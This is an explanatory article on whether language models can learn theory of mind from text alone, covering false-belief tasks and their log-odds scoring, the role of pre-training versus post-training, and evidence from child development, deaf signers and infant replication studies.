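# Theory of mind from text pre-training, and the limits of training data

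## Theory of mind, its tests, and what pre-training does

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists soon began studying it in children. Researchers have recently begun to test for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text. These programs can often correctly complete a story in which a character is mistaken about something. Researchers disagree about what this success shows and whether text alone could produce it.

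*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), lists seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication. According to the survey, tests of language models cover beliefs most. Most of the evidence on learning from text also concerns beliefs.

### The false-belief task

To test whether someone can attribute beliefs to others, psychologists use stories in which a character is wrong about something. If John knows where his book is, anyone else who knows can predict where he will look without considering his beliefs. Predictions based on the book's location and predictions based on John's beliefs differ only when John is wrong about where it is. In a false-belief task, the person being tested therefore predicts where a character will look for an object that someone else has moved without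 the character's knowledge.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the best-known early version with children in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard when asked where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith staged the same plot with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and many people now know the task by those names.

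The version for language models is a short written passage that breaks off before its last word:

> John puts a book in the box and takes a scarf out of the basket. He goes to the kitchen. In his absence Mary takes the book out of the box and leaves it in the basket. John comes back and wants to read. John looks for the book in the

John did not see the move, so the right word is "box". In the companion passage, John watches Mary move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so his belief is true and the right word is "basket". The passages are otherwise almost identical, so a difference between the two completions has to come from what the text implies about John's knowledge. Both passages require a first-order judgement, which involves only one attribution of belief. "Where does Mary think John will look?" would be second-order, because the reader must attribute to Mary a belief about John's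 belief.

Most of the work on open models uses passages from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper has 12 stories on this pattern, each in 16 versions, for 192 passages in all. The versions vary whether John is present, which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, and each place appears exactly twice. A model that always repeated the most recent location would therefore gain no advantage across the whole set. The last sentence is either implicit, as in "John looks for the book in the", or explicit, as in "John thinks the book is in the".

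Even a careful version of the task is imperfect. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that critics find it both too narrow, because it leaves out emotions and intentions, and too broad, because passing it requires other capacities such as executive function (the control of one's own attention and impulses). Developmental psychologists also disagree about the role of language. Some hold that infants under two can pass versions that don't depend on complex language, while others accept only a language-based test as evidence that a child understands false belief.

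### Scoring a completion

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. A researcher therefore has no need to put a question to it. It is enough to feed in the passage up to "in the" and compare the probabilities of the two places. The usual measure is the log odds:

log odds = log₂( p(box) / p(basket) )

The value is positive when "box" is more likely than "basket", negative when it is less likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. Each increase of one doubles the ratio of the probability of "box" to that of "basket". In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) count a positive value as correct when the character's belief is false, and a value of zero or below as correct when the belief is true.

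Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.15 when John is absent. The rest goes to other words, such as "kitchen". The ratio is 2, the log odds are +1, and the answer is correct. When John is present, the same model gives "box" 0.05 and "basket" 0.40. The ratio is one eighth, the log odds are −3, and the answer is again correct. The table compares this model, A, with two others, whose probabilities are also invented.

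| Model | John absent: p(box), p(basket) | Log odds | John present: p(box), p(basket) | Log odds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.15 | +1 | 0.05, 0.40 | −3 | 2 of 2 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20 | −1 | 0.05, 0.40 | −3 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 0.30, 0.15 | +1 | 0.30, 0.15 | +1 | 1 of 2 |

Models B and C both have 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but they behave differently. C favours "box" whatever John has seen. B favours "basket" each time, perhaps because the book really is there, but less strongly when John was away, and its log odds shift by two units between the two passages. Because a model can respond to what a character knows and still get many passages wrong, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and sensitivity. Sensitivity here means a systematic shift of the log odds with the character's knowledge across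 all the passages.

Models work with pieces of words, so if "basket" takes two pieces, Trott and colleagues add the log probabilities of both. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the possibility that "box" is only the beginning of a longer word, such as "boxcar".

### What pre-training and post-training do

The pieces are tokens, the units of text that a model processes; a token is on average about 0.8 of an English word. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty is

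penalty = −log₂ p(actual next token)

so that a probability of one half costs 1 and a probability of one eighth costs 3. The procedure then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Trott and colleagues tested in 2022, has about 175 billion of them. Over trillions of tokens these small corrections produce a model that predicts text well. The penalty contains no term for beliefs or characters, and a passage about John counts in exactly the same way as a recipe.

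*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the trained model works. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state for every position in the text. Attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position after the final layer. In the passage above, whatever the model has extracted about John's trip to the kitchen can therefore affect the choice between "box" and "basket" only if attention carries it to the final "the".

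A base model is one that has only been through pre-training. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference optimization, it learns to favour whichever of two candidate answers people or another AI system judged better. Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

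Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. One example is *Olmo 3*, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data as well as its models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pre-training data of the 7-billion-parameter version at 23.7 terabytes, or about 5.9 trillion tokens at four bytes each. It puts the post-training data of the family at 45 billion tokens, so the pre-training data is roughly 130 times larger.

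### Why "text alone" is a strict condition

A learner trained only on text can learn only from distributional statistics, the patterns of which words occur with which. Trott and colleagues observed in 2022 that its training includes no social interaction or experience of a physical environment. Its designers also build no notion of agents or beliefs into the network. These limits make the learner informative about people. If it still became sensitive to John's beliefs, that would weaken the claim that people need an inborn mechanism or non-linguistic experience to do the same. If the learner had other sources of information, nobody could tell which of them had produced the sensitivity.

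The assistants people use every day have such sources. Post-training brings in human judgements about which answers are good, and many current systems also learn from images. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that the term "large language model" now often covers systems that process pictures, computer code and commands to other software. Commercial developers seldom disclose enough to separate these influences. Trott and colleagues (2026) complain that most providers of closed models do not publish the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the details of instruction tuning, and that outsiders can hardly check whether the test passages were in the training data.

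The 2022 study excluded models tuned on human feedback because such tuning adds a signal beyond the statistics of language. But its main analysis used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The untuned version appeared only in an exploratory comparison.

An assistant's success on false-belief tests is not safe evidence of what a model learns from text alone, because post-training may have contributed to it. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns what it knows in pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. If so, the assistant's success would still be evidence about text. The hypothesis has some support, but Rivière and colleagues found that post-training improved false-belief performance most in the passages that best diagnose the ability, those with an absent character and no mention of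 what he thinks. Post-training may have revealed an existing ability or added to it, and a test of text alone cannot assume either.

Base models with published training data therefore give the cleanest test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and established that it contained none of the 192 passages. The developers of OLMo 2 have also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can track how an ability changes as the model trains on more text.

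Even a "base" model may have been trained on more than raw text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the first stage of OLMo 2's training uses web pages, computer code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedic text. A second, shorter stage, called mid-training, comes before any official post-training and includes FLAN, a collection of instruction data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that this stage also contains synthetic data meant to strengthen weak skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar stage for the later family, with 100 billion tokens that include machine-written mathematics. A strict test would use the checkpoint from the end of the first stage, as Rivière and colleagues do in their main comparison of model sizes.

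A base model's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Laubrock trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to tell whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked, and post-training corrected this. These tests concerned truth rather than belief, and completing a sentence is less demanding than answering a question. Still, a base model that puts "basket" where "box" belongs may contain information about John that its output does not use.

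### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Suppose that a base model completed all 192 passages correctly. Would it have a theory of mind? Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from two different standards for "having" one. They picture the ability as a mapping *f* from an observed action *A* to the mental state *M* behind it. A person computes *M* = *f*(*A*), and a model computes *M*′ = *f*′(*A*). On the standard of behaviour matching, the model has a theory of mind if it answers as people do, so that *M*′ = *M*. Computation matching is stricter and requires that *f*′ = *f*: the model must also reach the answers by the kind of computation people use. (The passage about John runs partly in the other direction, from what he saw to what he will do, but the distinction carries over.)

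For example, a program with a large enough table of stored products gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, so it meets the first standard but fails the second. Hu and colleagues also imagine a robot taking the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a red dot on its forehead after looking in a mirror. An engineer programs the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes, but it would be odd to conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is worthless for children.

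Hu and colleagues favour the stricter standard, partly because nobody could write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also think the distinction explains why published findings conflict, since most positive claims rest on matching answers and most negative ones rest on altered stories meant to reveal a different way of reaching the answer. Both sets of findings could therefore be right.

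One difficulty with the stricter standard is that psychologists disagree about what *f* is in people. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge about how mental states cause behaviour, while according to simulation theory, they imagine being in the other person's place and run their own mental processes. It is also unclear how closely two computations must match to count as the same when one runs in neurons and the other in a matrix of numbers. Trott and colleagues recall the philosopher Ned Block's worry that a criterion based only on behaviour may attribute minds to things that lack them, while one based on the details of human processing may exclude minds merely because they are unlike ours.

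The dispute about text thus contains two questions, and a "yes" to one does not settle the other. The first is whether pre-training on text can produce the performance, so that a model's completions follow what characters know and believe. The log odds of base models bear directly on this, as does the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that a learner's input is too thin to explain what it comes to know. The second is whether text can also produce a model of minds, a general computation that predicts what someone will do from what they have seen and what they want. Scores on a fixed set of stories are weak evidence of such a model, since a rich enough store of associations might produce them too. Researchers have to change the stories in ways that would make a shortcut fail, or intervene on a model's internal states and see whether its prediction about John changes with them.

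## The case that text is enough

According to the language exposure hypothesis, people acquire theory of mind partly from the language they hear. Developmental psychologists who favour it point to verbs such as "know" and "believe", the structure of conversation, and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", an example Trott and colleagues gave in 2022. Under this hypothesis, inborn abilities and life among other people may also contribute. A stronger claim is that text is enough, so that a learner trained only to predict the next token of a text would come to respond to what people know and believe. Michal Kosinski's 2023 claim that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models made this view widely known.

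### Why prediction would reward tracking beliefs

In *Little Red Riding Hood*, a wolf learns that a girl is going to her grandmother's cottage. He gets there first, eats the grandmother, puts on her clothes and lies down in her bed. The girl walks in knowing none of this, and van Duijn and colleagues observe in their textbook that the story revolves around what she does not know.

Suppose a model has to predict two words in a new telling of the tale. The girl goes up to the bed and says "Good morning, ...", and the next word is "Grandmother". A few lines later the narrator says that the blanket hardly covered the "...", and the next word is "wolf". Both words refer to the same animal. A model that tracked only who was really in the bed would predict "wolf" well but "Grandmother" badly. The table shows the penalty, −log₂ p, for two models, using invented probabilities.

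| What the model keeps track of | p("Grandmother") in the girl's greeting | p("wolf") in the narrator's sentence | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the bed | 1/16 | 1/2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Who is in the bed, and who the girl thinks is there | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the penalty, so it favours changes that bring the first model closer to the second. Nobody has to tell the model that beliefs exist. The same information helps predict other parts of the story. The girl comes closer to the bed, whereas someone who knew the truth would run. When she remarks on the big ears, the wolf replies that they are for hearing her better, which makes sense only because he wants her to keep believing he is her grandmother. To predict his lines well, a model would benefit from tracking what the wolf thinks the girl thinks, which is a second-order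 state.

A model could memorize this dialogue, since the tale is so common, so the argument depends on stories that the model has not seen before. Fiction contains many plots about disguises, stolen letters, overheard remarks and people who left the room too early. A rule such as "after a disguise, use the name of the person imitated" works for the wolf but not for a stolen letter, whereas a record of what each character has seen and heard helps with all of these plots. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, defenders of the argument expect that one general method will eventually need fewer of them than a separate shortcut for every plot. This expectation can fail, and a small change to the story would reveal the failure. If a woodcutter stops the girl at the door and tells her what has happened, a model that has only memorized the tale will still predict "Grandmother", while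 a model that tracks what she knows will give the word a lower probability.

So far this shows only that tracking beliefs would help a model predict text, and models might never learn to do it through training. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about training in general. In *Large Language Models*, they argue that word prediction is a powerful training signal, and that models learn to represent grammatical structure and relations of meaning, without being explicitly trained to, because these help with prediction.

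The clearest demonstration uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and turn over their opponent's. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on sequences of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could recover the position of the discs from the model's internal activations. When the researchers altered this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the model had learned a hidden state from sequences alone and used it in its predictions. The example matters here because beliefs are also hidden states that explain a visible sequence. But the pressure to discover beliefs is weaker, because a model can predict most sentences fairly well without considering them, whereas the legality of every Othello move depends on the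 board.

The choice of training sequences also matters. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that an Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether its internal board was coherent, but one trained on human championship games did not. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that random play reaches far more of the possible positions. They expect models trained on human writing to form partly inconsistent sketches of the world, because people write only about what seems worth describing. This is less discouraging for theory of mind, because what others think, want and get wrong is among people's favorite subjects to write about.

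### What text contains about minds

In one respect, text is better material for learning about minds than silent observation, because a writer can state what people believe, while an observer has to infer it from what they do. The sentence "Anna hid the letter while Tom was asleep, so he thought it was still in the drawer and looked there first" contains what Tom failed to see, what he believed as a result and what he did about it, and it states how these are connected. Gossip ("she only said yes because she thought he was leaving"), advice columns and court reports have the same form.

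Fiction is probably the richest source of text for learning theory of mind. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts amount to large training sets for it, full of characters who wonder, pretend and fail to notice things. They think abstractions from this material likely play a major role in how models answer theory-of-mind tests, though they say the mechanism is still unknown. They also cite a long tradition of research in which the ability to tell and follow stories supports the development of theory of mind in children, adolescents and adults.

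Grammar helps as well. The psychologists de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, compare two sentences:

> Miriam said that she baked the bread.
> Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread.

Only the first sentence can be true if Miriam never baked anything. The clause "that she baked the bread" is a sentential complement, and in the form that matters here it occurs only with verbs of communication and mental states, such as "say", "think" and "believe". It lets a speaker attribute a false statement to somebody within a true sentence. This is a useful cue for a learner of distributional statistics, because what follows "thinks that" may conflict with the rest of the story, while what follows "after" rarely does.

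De Villiers and de Villiers believe that children learn much of this grammar from verbs of speech. Children can't see what someone believes, but they can compare what someone said with the facts, and they will have heard quarrels like "You said you fed the dog but you did not!" Text allows the same comparison whenever a character's lie or mistake appears alongside the narrator's account of events.

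Models appear to pick up finer points of this vocabulary. In 2022 Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards the object's original place after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards its actual place after "Sean goes to get the book from the". "Thinks" therefore made GPT-3 more likely to complete the sentence as if Sean had a false belief. This makes sense, since a speaker with no doubts about the book's location would normally just state it. Trott and colleagues' later study found the same tendency in people. The effect in people was well within the range of effects across the 41 open models tested, so the statistics of language could in principle account for this human habit.

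Rich material does not guarantee that a model can use it, however. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023; not the later survey of the same name) compared 11 models with 73 schoolchildren aged seven to ten. Books and internet forums are rich in irony, jokes, sarcasm and misunderstanding, and the researchers think this may explain why the larger instruction-tuned models coped well with stories about white lies and double bluffs. Yet none of the four base models matched the children's average across all the tests, though the researchers acknowledge that the format may have concealed what these models had learned. They also suggest that the Sally-Anne task is harder for models because it depends on reasoning about people acting in a physical setting, which text captures only in a limited way. Novels, for example, usually explain a misunderstanding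 in more detail than where everyone was standing.

### Language and false belief in children

Children who know more language do better on false-belief tasks, as we would expect if language carries this much information about minds. In a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan, Astington and Dack, as reported by de Villiers and de Villiers, receptive vocabulary (the words a child understands) accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief performance, semantics for 23%, general language for 27% and syntax for 29%. Memory for complements accounted for 44%, though fewer studies had measured it. To test this, researchers tell a child that a woman said she found her slipper, show the child that it was really a mouse, and ask what the woman said she found. Three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", even though they have just heard the word "slipper".

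De Villiers and de Villiers have long argued that complements are special, but not everyone agrees. A later meta-analysis by Farrar and colleagues covered 18 studies that measured both complements and general language, and general language was the better explanation in ten of them. Six of those ten concerned Cantonese or Korean, languages in which the verb itself can indicate whether a belief is true. The case for text can hold whichever view is right, because a large body of text supplies vocabulary and conversation as well as complements.

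A correlation doesn't show the direction of influence. Children might understand false beliefs first and then learn to talk about them. To test the direction, de Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children from subsidized preschools in Texas and Florida, aged three to five at the start. They tested the children in September and again in April or May, each time with 14 false-belief questions and measures of vocabulary, grammar and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress a tempting response). At the first session, inhibitory control, vocabulary and complements all contributed to false-belief performance. By the second, comprehension of complements was the main direct influence, and the other two affected performance largely through it. De Villiers and Pyers had expected false-belief understanding to come first, but in their earlier study of only 28 children, complements did. Brandt and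 colleagues, however, followed 45 children and found influence in both directions.

Farrant and colleagues studied exposure more directly. They assessed 91 Australian children twice over a year and recorded how much their mothers talked about mental states. This talk was related to the children's false-belief understanding, but only through the children's own command of complements. Hearing about minds seems to have helped to the extent that the child could understand the language. The review *Environmental Language Factors in Theory of Mind Development* likewise notes that a child's language skills limit how much of a conversation about minds the child can follow.

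Experiments provide stronger evidence about causes, because the researcher decides who gets which experience. Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003), in *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind*, took sixty preschoolers who had failed both a false-belief test and a test of complements and assigned them at random to different kinds of training. Practice with complements improved their performance on false-belief tasks. In the same year, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, gave three-year-olds three training sessions and varied what these contained:

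| Training | Improvement in false-belief understanding |
|---|---|
| Deceptive objects, without accompanying language | No |
| Deceptive objects, with talk that shifted between perspectives but used no mental-state words | Yes |
| Sentences with complements, without deceptive objects | Yes |
| Talk that shifted between perspectives, together with complements | Yes, the most |

Deceptive objects look like something they are not, so every child who handled one could make a mistake and discover it. Without language, that experience made no measurable difference. In later training studies, complements have not always helped by themselves; in some, children improved only when the training also confronted them with conflicting points of view. De Villiers and de Villiers describe a study of Mandarin-speaking children in which training with verbs of communication was enough to improve false-belief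 reasoning. This fits their idea that children learn about belief from talk about what people say.

### Deaf children and Nicaraguan signers

Training lasts for days or weeks, but deafness can restrict access to language for years, so researchers have used it to study children who have a family and a social life but little language. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. Their language may lag several years behind, though they usually have no other developmental problem. De Villiers and de Villiers report that these children are also late to understand false beliefs, and that their vocabulary and grasp of complements predict when they will. The delay appears even in tests that use pictures and very few words, so the children are probably not just misunderstanding the questions. *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* reports that grasp of complements is also related to performance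 on false-belief tests with few words in autistic children and in children with developmental language disorder. In one comparison, deaf children matched hearing children on executive function and in games that required them to deceive someone, but still did worse on false belief, so poor self-control is not a good explanation either.

Deaf children at special boarding schools in Nicaragua began inventing a sign language in the 1970s. The first generation's grammar was incomplete and had no sophisticated way to indicate another person's perspective; later generations of pupils filled these gaps. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave signers a nonverbal false-belief test. Signers who could express the content of a thought, such as what someone believed about an object, passed, while those who couldn't failed, even as adults. Older signers could perform worse than younger ones, the reverse of what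 normally happens. These adults had lived among other people all their lives, so a lack of social experience can hardly explain the result, although the generations may have differed in other ways too.

Some deaf adults, called homesigners, have no shared sign language and communicate with their families in gestures they invented. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied homesigners and concluded that watching people interact does not produce false-belief understanding without linguistic input.

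The evidence on deafness is less clear for more advanced abilities. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults who did worse than hearing people on sarcasm, double bluff and second-order false belief. The age at which they had learned to sign made no significant difference, and a small group of native signers did no better than the rest. The review also criticizes the testing, which probably relied on written language. In *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, Tager-Flusberg (2011) cautions that language delay explains only part of the difficulty autistic people have with theory of mind. The connection with language is best established for explicit false-belief tasks in early childhood, but infants who seem to track beliefs before they can speak are a problem even for that connection.

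### From contributing to sufficing

These studies cannot show that language is enough, because every child and signer in them had a body, a family and a lifetime of dealing with other people. Lohmann and Tomasello's three-year-olds may have learned from a few sentences because they already knew what it is like to want a toy or look for it in the wrong place. The language could have organized knowledge that came from elsewhere. The studies do support the language exposure hypothesis, which requires only that language contribute to theory of mind.

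To show that language alone can produce theory of mind, researchers would have to test a learner that has language and nothing else. Homesigners have company but very little language, and most children have plenty of both. Nobody has language without company, and raising a child that way would be unethical. A model trained only on text learns from language alone, so its success would be evidence that language can be enough.

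Critics have objected that children cannot learn a language by listening to the radio, and that a model trained on internet text is in the same position. Van Dijk and colleagues answer that a model can be informative without learning as a child does, because it shows what a learner can in principle extract from the statistics of text. They give the example of ambiguous words. Psychologists had proposed complex mechanisms to explain how people represent the several meanings of such words, until Cevoli and colleagues (2023) showed that a language model's distributional information already contained those meanings. People might still have the mechanisms, but this finding removed the argument that they must. Defenders of text hope to remove the argument for an inborn theory of mind in the same way.

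Trott and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model can learn from text to respond to false beliefs from the stronger claim that the statistics of language fully explain how people do so. To test the stronger claim, they predicted people's answers from the model's log odds for the same passages, then added whether the character had seen the object move. If the statistics of language fully explained people's answers, this addition would not improve the prediction. It improved the prediction for GPT-3 and later for all 41 open models, so the results support the first claim more than the second.

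A model's failure is hard to interpret, and so is its success, as a summary of the research for the Cognitive Science Society explains. Psychologists accept false-belief tasks as strong evidence that children and animals attribute beliefs. If they accept the same evidence for GPT-3, they have to grant it some ability to represent beliefs. If they reject it because GPT-3 only predicts words, they have to admit that something without that ability can pass the test. The summary recommends a wider range of tasks.

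Researchers can also run experiments on a model that would be impossible with a child. Van Dijk and colleagues describe ablation studies, in which researchers remove one kind of sentence from the training data and check whether the model still learns a related piece of grammar. The same method could settle part of the debate about complements in theory of mind. Researchers would train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with all clauses of the form "thinks that" or "said that" removed, then compare how well each model distinguished between a John who saw the book move and one who was in the kitchen.

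## The case that text is too poor, and the answer from scale

Language may contain a lot about minds but still too little for a learner to work out what a belief is. Critics who suspect this usually start from the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which Noam Chomsky made about children and grammar in the 1960s. Psychologists later applied it to theory of mind, and other researchers have since raised related objections about machines.

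### Chomsky's argument about grammar

English speakers turn "The girl can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences could adopt either of two rules: move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only in longer sentences, such as "The girl who is singing can swim". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the girl who singing can swim?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Can the girl who is singing swim?" Sentences that would show a child which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of the speech that adults address to children, and adults rarely explain what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Yet from about age four and a half, children consistently follow the main-clause rule.

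The example is a standard one, and Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning behind it in five steps:

1. A learner has to find the correct generalization among many possible ones.
2. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it fails to rule out most of the alternatives.
3. Learners reliably arrive at the correct generalization anyway.
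4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this with the available input.
5. Learners must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them.

The conclusion is stronger than the fourth step warrants, since a procedure may exist even if nobody can see how it would work. Opponents of the argument have looked for such a procedure. They say that children learn a lot from indirect evidence (sentences of related kinds) and that general abilities, such as tracking which words occur together, are more powerful than Chomsky allowed. A working learner with no language-specific biases that reached the right rule from a child's input would refute the argument as it applies to that rule. Linguists care about language models largely because a model might be such a learner.

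### From grammar to beliefs

A child who watches other people faces a similar choice between rules. "People look for things where the things are" and "people look for things where they believe the things are" nearly always predict the same behavior, because people are usually right about where their things are. Their predictions differ only when somebody is mistaken, and even then the child sees only a person looking in the wrong cupboard, not the false belief behind the search.

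Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, emphasize that beliefs are invisible, so a parent can't point to one and name it as they could a dog. They doubt that children learn the concept of belief from their parents, and conclude that theory of mind has a "specific innate basis". It is specific because the processes behind it do not apply to other subjects, and innate because its essential character is part of our genetic endowment. Their claim covers only the basic concepts of belief, desire and pretence. People's later beliefs about minds, such as those about witchcraft or karma, can vary freely.

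They also point out that children everywhere seem to acquire these concepts at roughly the same ages, though they concede that the cross-cultural data were limited. Beliefs about astronomy, by contrast, differ a good deal between cultures. Scientists who start from the same evidence may eventually agree, but only after long arguments, and children don't have such arguments about whether beliefs exist.

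An innate mechanism can still need help from the environment. Scholl and Leslie compare it to vision, which does not develop properly in an animal deprived of light at the critical age. They can therefore answer the evidence from deafness by saying that late access to language might delay the mechanism, or even fail to trigger it, even though children do not learn the concept from language. This answer is coherent, but it makes the view harder to test, because a nativist (someone who holds that the knowledge is innate) can accept almost any effect of language on when false-belief understanding appears. Only an effect on the understanding people eventually reach would count against the view.

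In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain describes a more general version of the argument based on timing. On this argument, knowledge must be innate if it routinely appears before a child could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it. Cain counts the philosopher Peter Carruthers among the defenders of massive modularity, the view that the mind consists of many specialized mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems and typically contain innate knowledge about them. The use of theory of mind, which psychologists often call mindreading, is a natural candidate for such a mechanism.

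If the argument from invisibility is right and beliefs are too abstract for anyone to learn about from experience, no amount of text should help a language model. The argument from timing is only that children acquire the concept of belief too early to have learned it, so a machine with more time and more data might still succeed.

### What infants expect other people to do

Children pass the standard false-belief task at about four, after years of conversation, so they could have learned much of what it requires from language. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) reported success on a false-belief test without words at 15 months, an age by which infants could have learned very little from language.

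Their method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect. Each infant watched an actor play with a toy slice of watermelon, hide it in a green box, and later reach into that box twice more. In one condition, the toy then moved into a yellow box while a closed door blocked the actor's view. The actor came back and reached into one box, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one, where she had left it. In another condition, she saw the toy move to the yellow box but missed its return to the green one, and the pattern reversed. In two further conditions her belief was true, and infants again looked longer when her reach did not match it.

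The study had 56 infants, seven in each of eight groups, after the researchers excluded another 14 for reasons such as inattention and fussiness. Simple habits could not explain the results, because infants who expected the actor to reach for the toy's real location, or for the box she had used before, would have looked longer at the wrong event in at least one condition.

A slightly richer habit could explain the infants' behaviour. They might have learned that people search for an object where they last saw it disappear, without attributing any belief to them. Onishi and Baillargeon considered this but preferred their own reading, first because they assume that children are born with an abstract system for interpreting behaviour in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs. Second, they had early results in which infants predicted where an actor would search even though she had to infer the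 toy's location from clues. Anyone using the experiment as evidence that such a system is innate cannot rely on the first reason, because it assumes what is in dispute. The second reason is stronger, because a rule about where people last saw things would not cover a location that the actor only inferred.

### Attempts to repeat the infant findings

More than 30 published papers have reported that children between six months and three years understand false beliefs. But in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues describe the field as being in a replication crisis. Many of them had run the failed replications themselves, and they were replying to a commentary in which Baillargeon and two colleagues blamed those failures largely on changes to the method. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues count 15 publications on false belief that used the looking-time method,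 11 of them by Baillargeon or her former students. Independent attempts had mostly failed to find the effect, and some of the null results went unpublished for years.

Burnside, Severdija and Poulin-Dubois reported an apparent success that may be the most damaging result. They replaced the human actor with a toy crane and found the same pattern of looking, even though adults who took part did not think the crane believed anything. Either infants attribute beliefs far too generously, or the looking times reflect some simpler process unrelated to beliefs.

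Other methods have had similar trouble:

| Study | Children | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) | 18-month-olds | Looking time | No clear expectation about a person with a false belief |
| Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) | 66 two-year-olds | Four measures, including anticipatory looking and a communication task | Anticipatory looking and the communication task did not replicate |
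| Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* | 160 two-year-olds | Anticipatory looking | About half looked to the right place, whatever the agent believed |

In anticipatory-looking tests, researchers record where a child looks before a person acts, assuming that the child looks where the person is about to reach. When Kampis and colleagues tried to replicate the original 2007 study, the children failed to anticipate the person's action even when they didn't need to consider the person's beliefs. Differences in method are unlikely to explain this, because the team followed the original procedure as closely as they could, used the original films, and included two of the 2007 researchers. Because of this failure, the team left open whether two-year-olds have a theory of mind, but concluded that this test can no longer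 serve as evidence that they do.

The largest effort so far is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories. Its report, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), covers 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The study tested whether people look differently when an agent knows where something is than when she doesn't, which is easier than tracking a false belief. It did not test false beliefs. Adults did look differently, but toddlers did not in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated what an agent with a simple goal would do. The report leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to show it.

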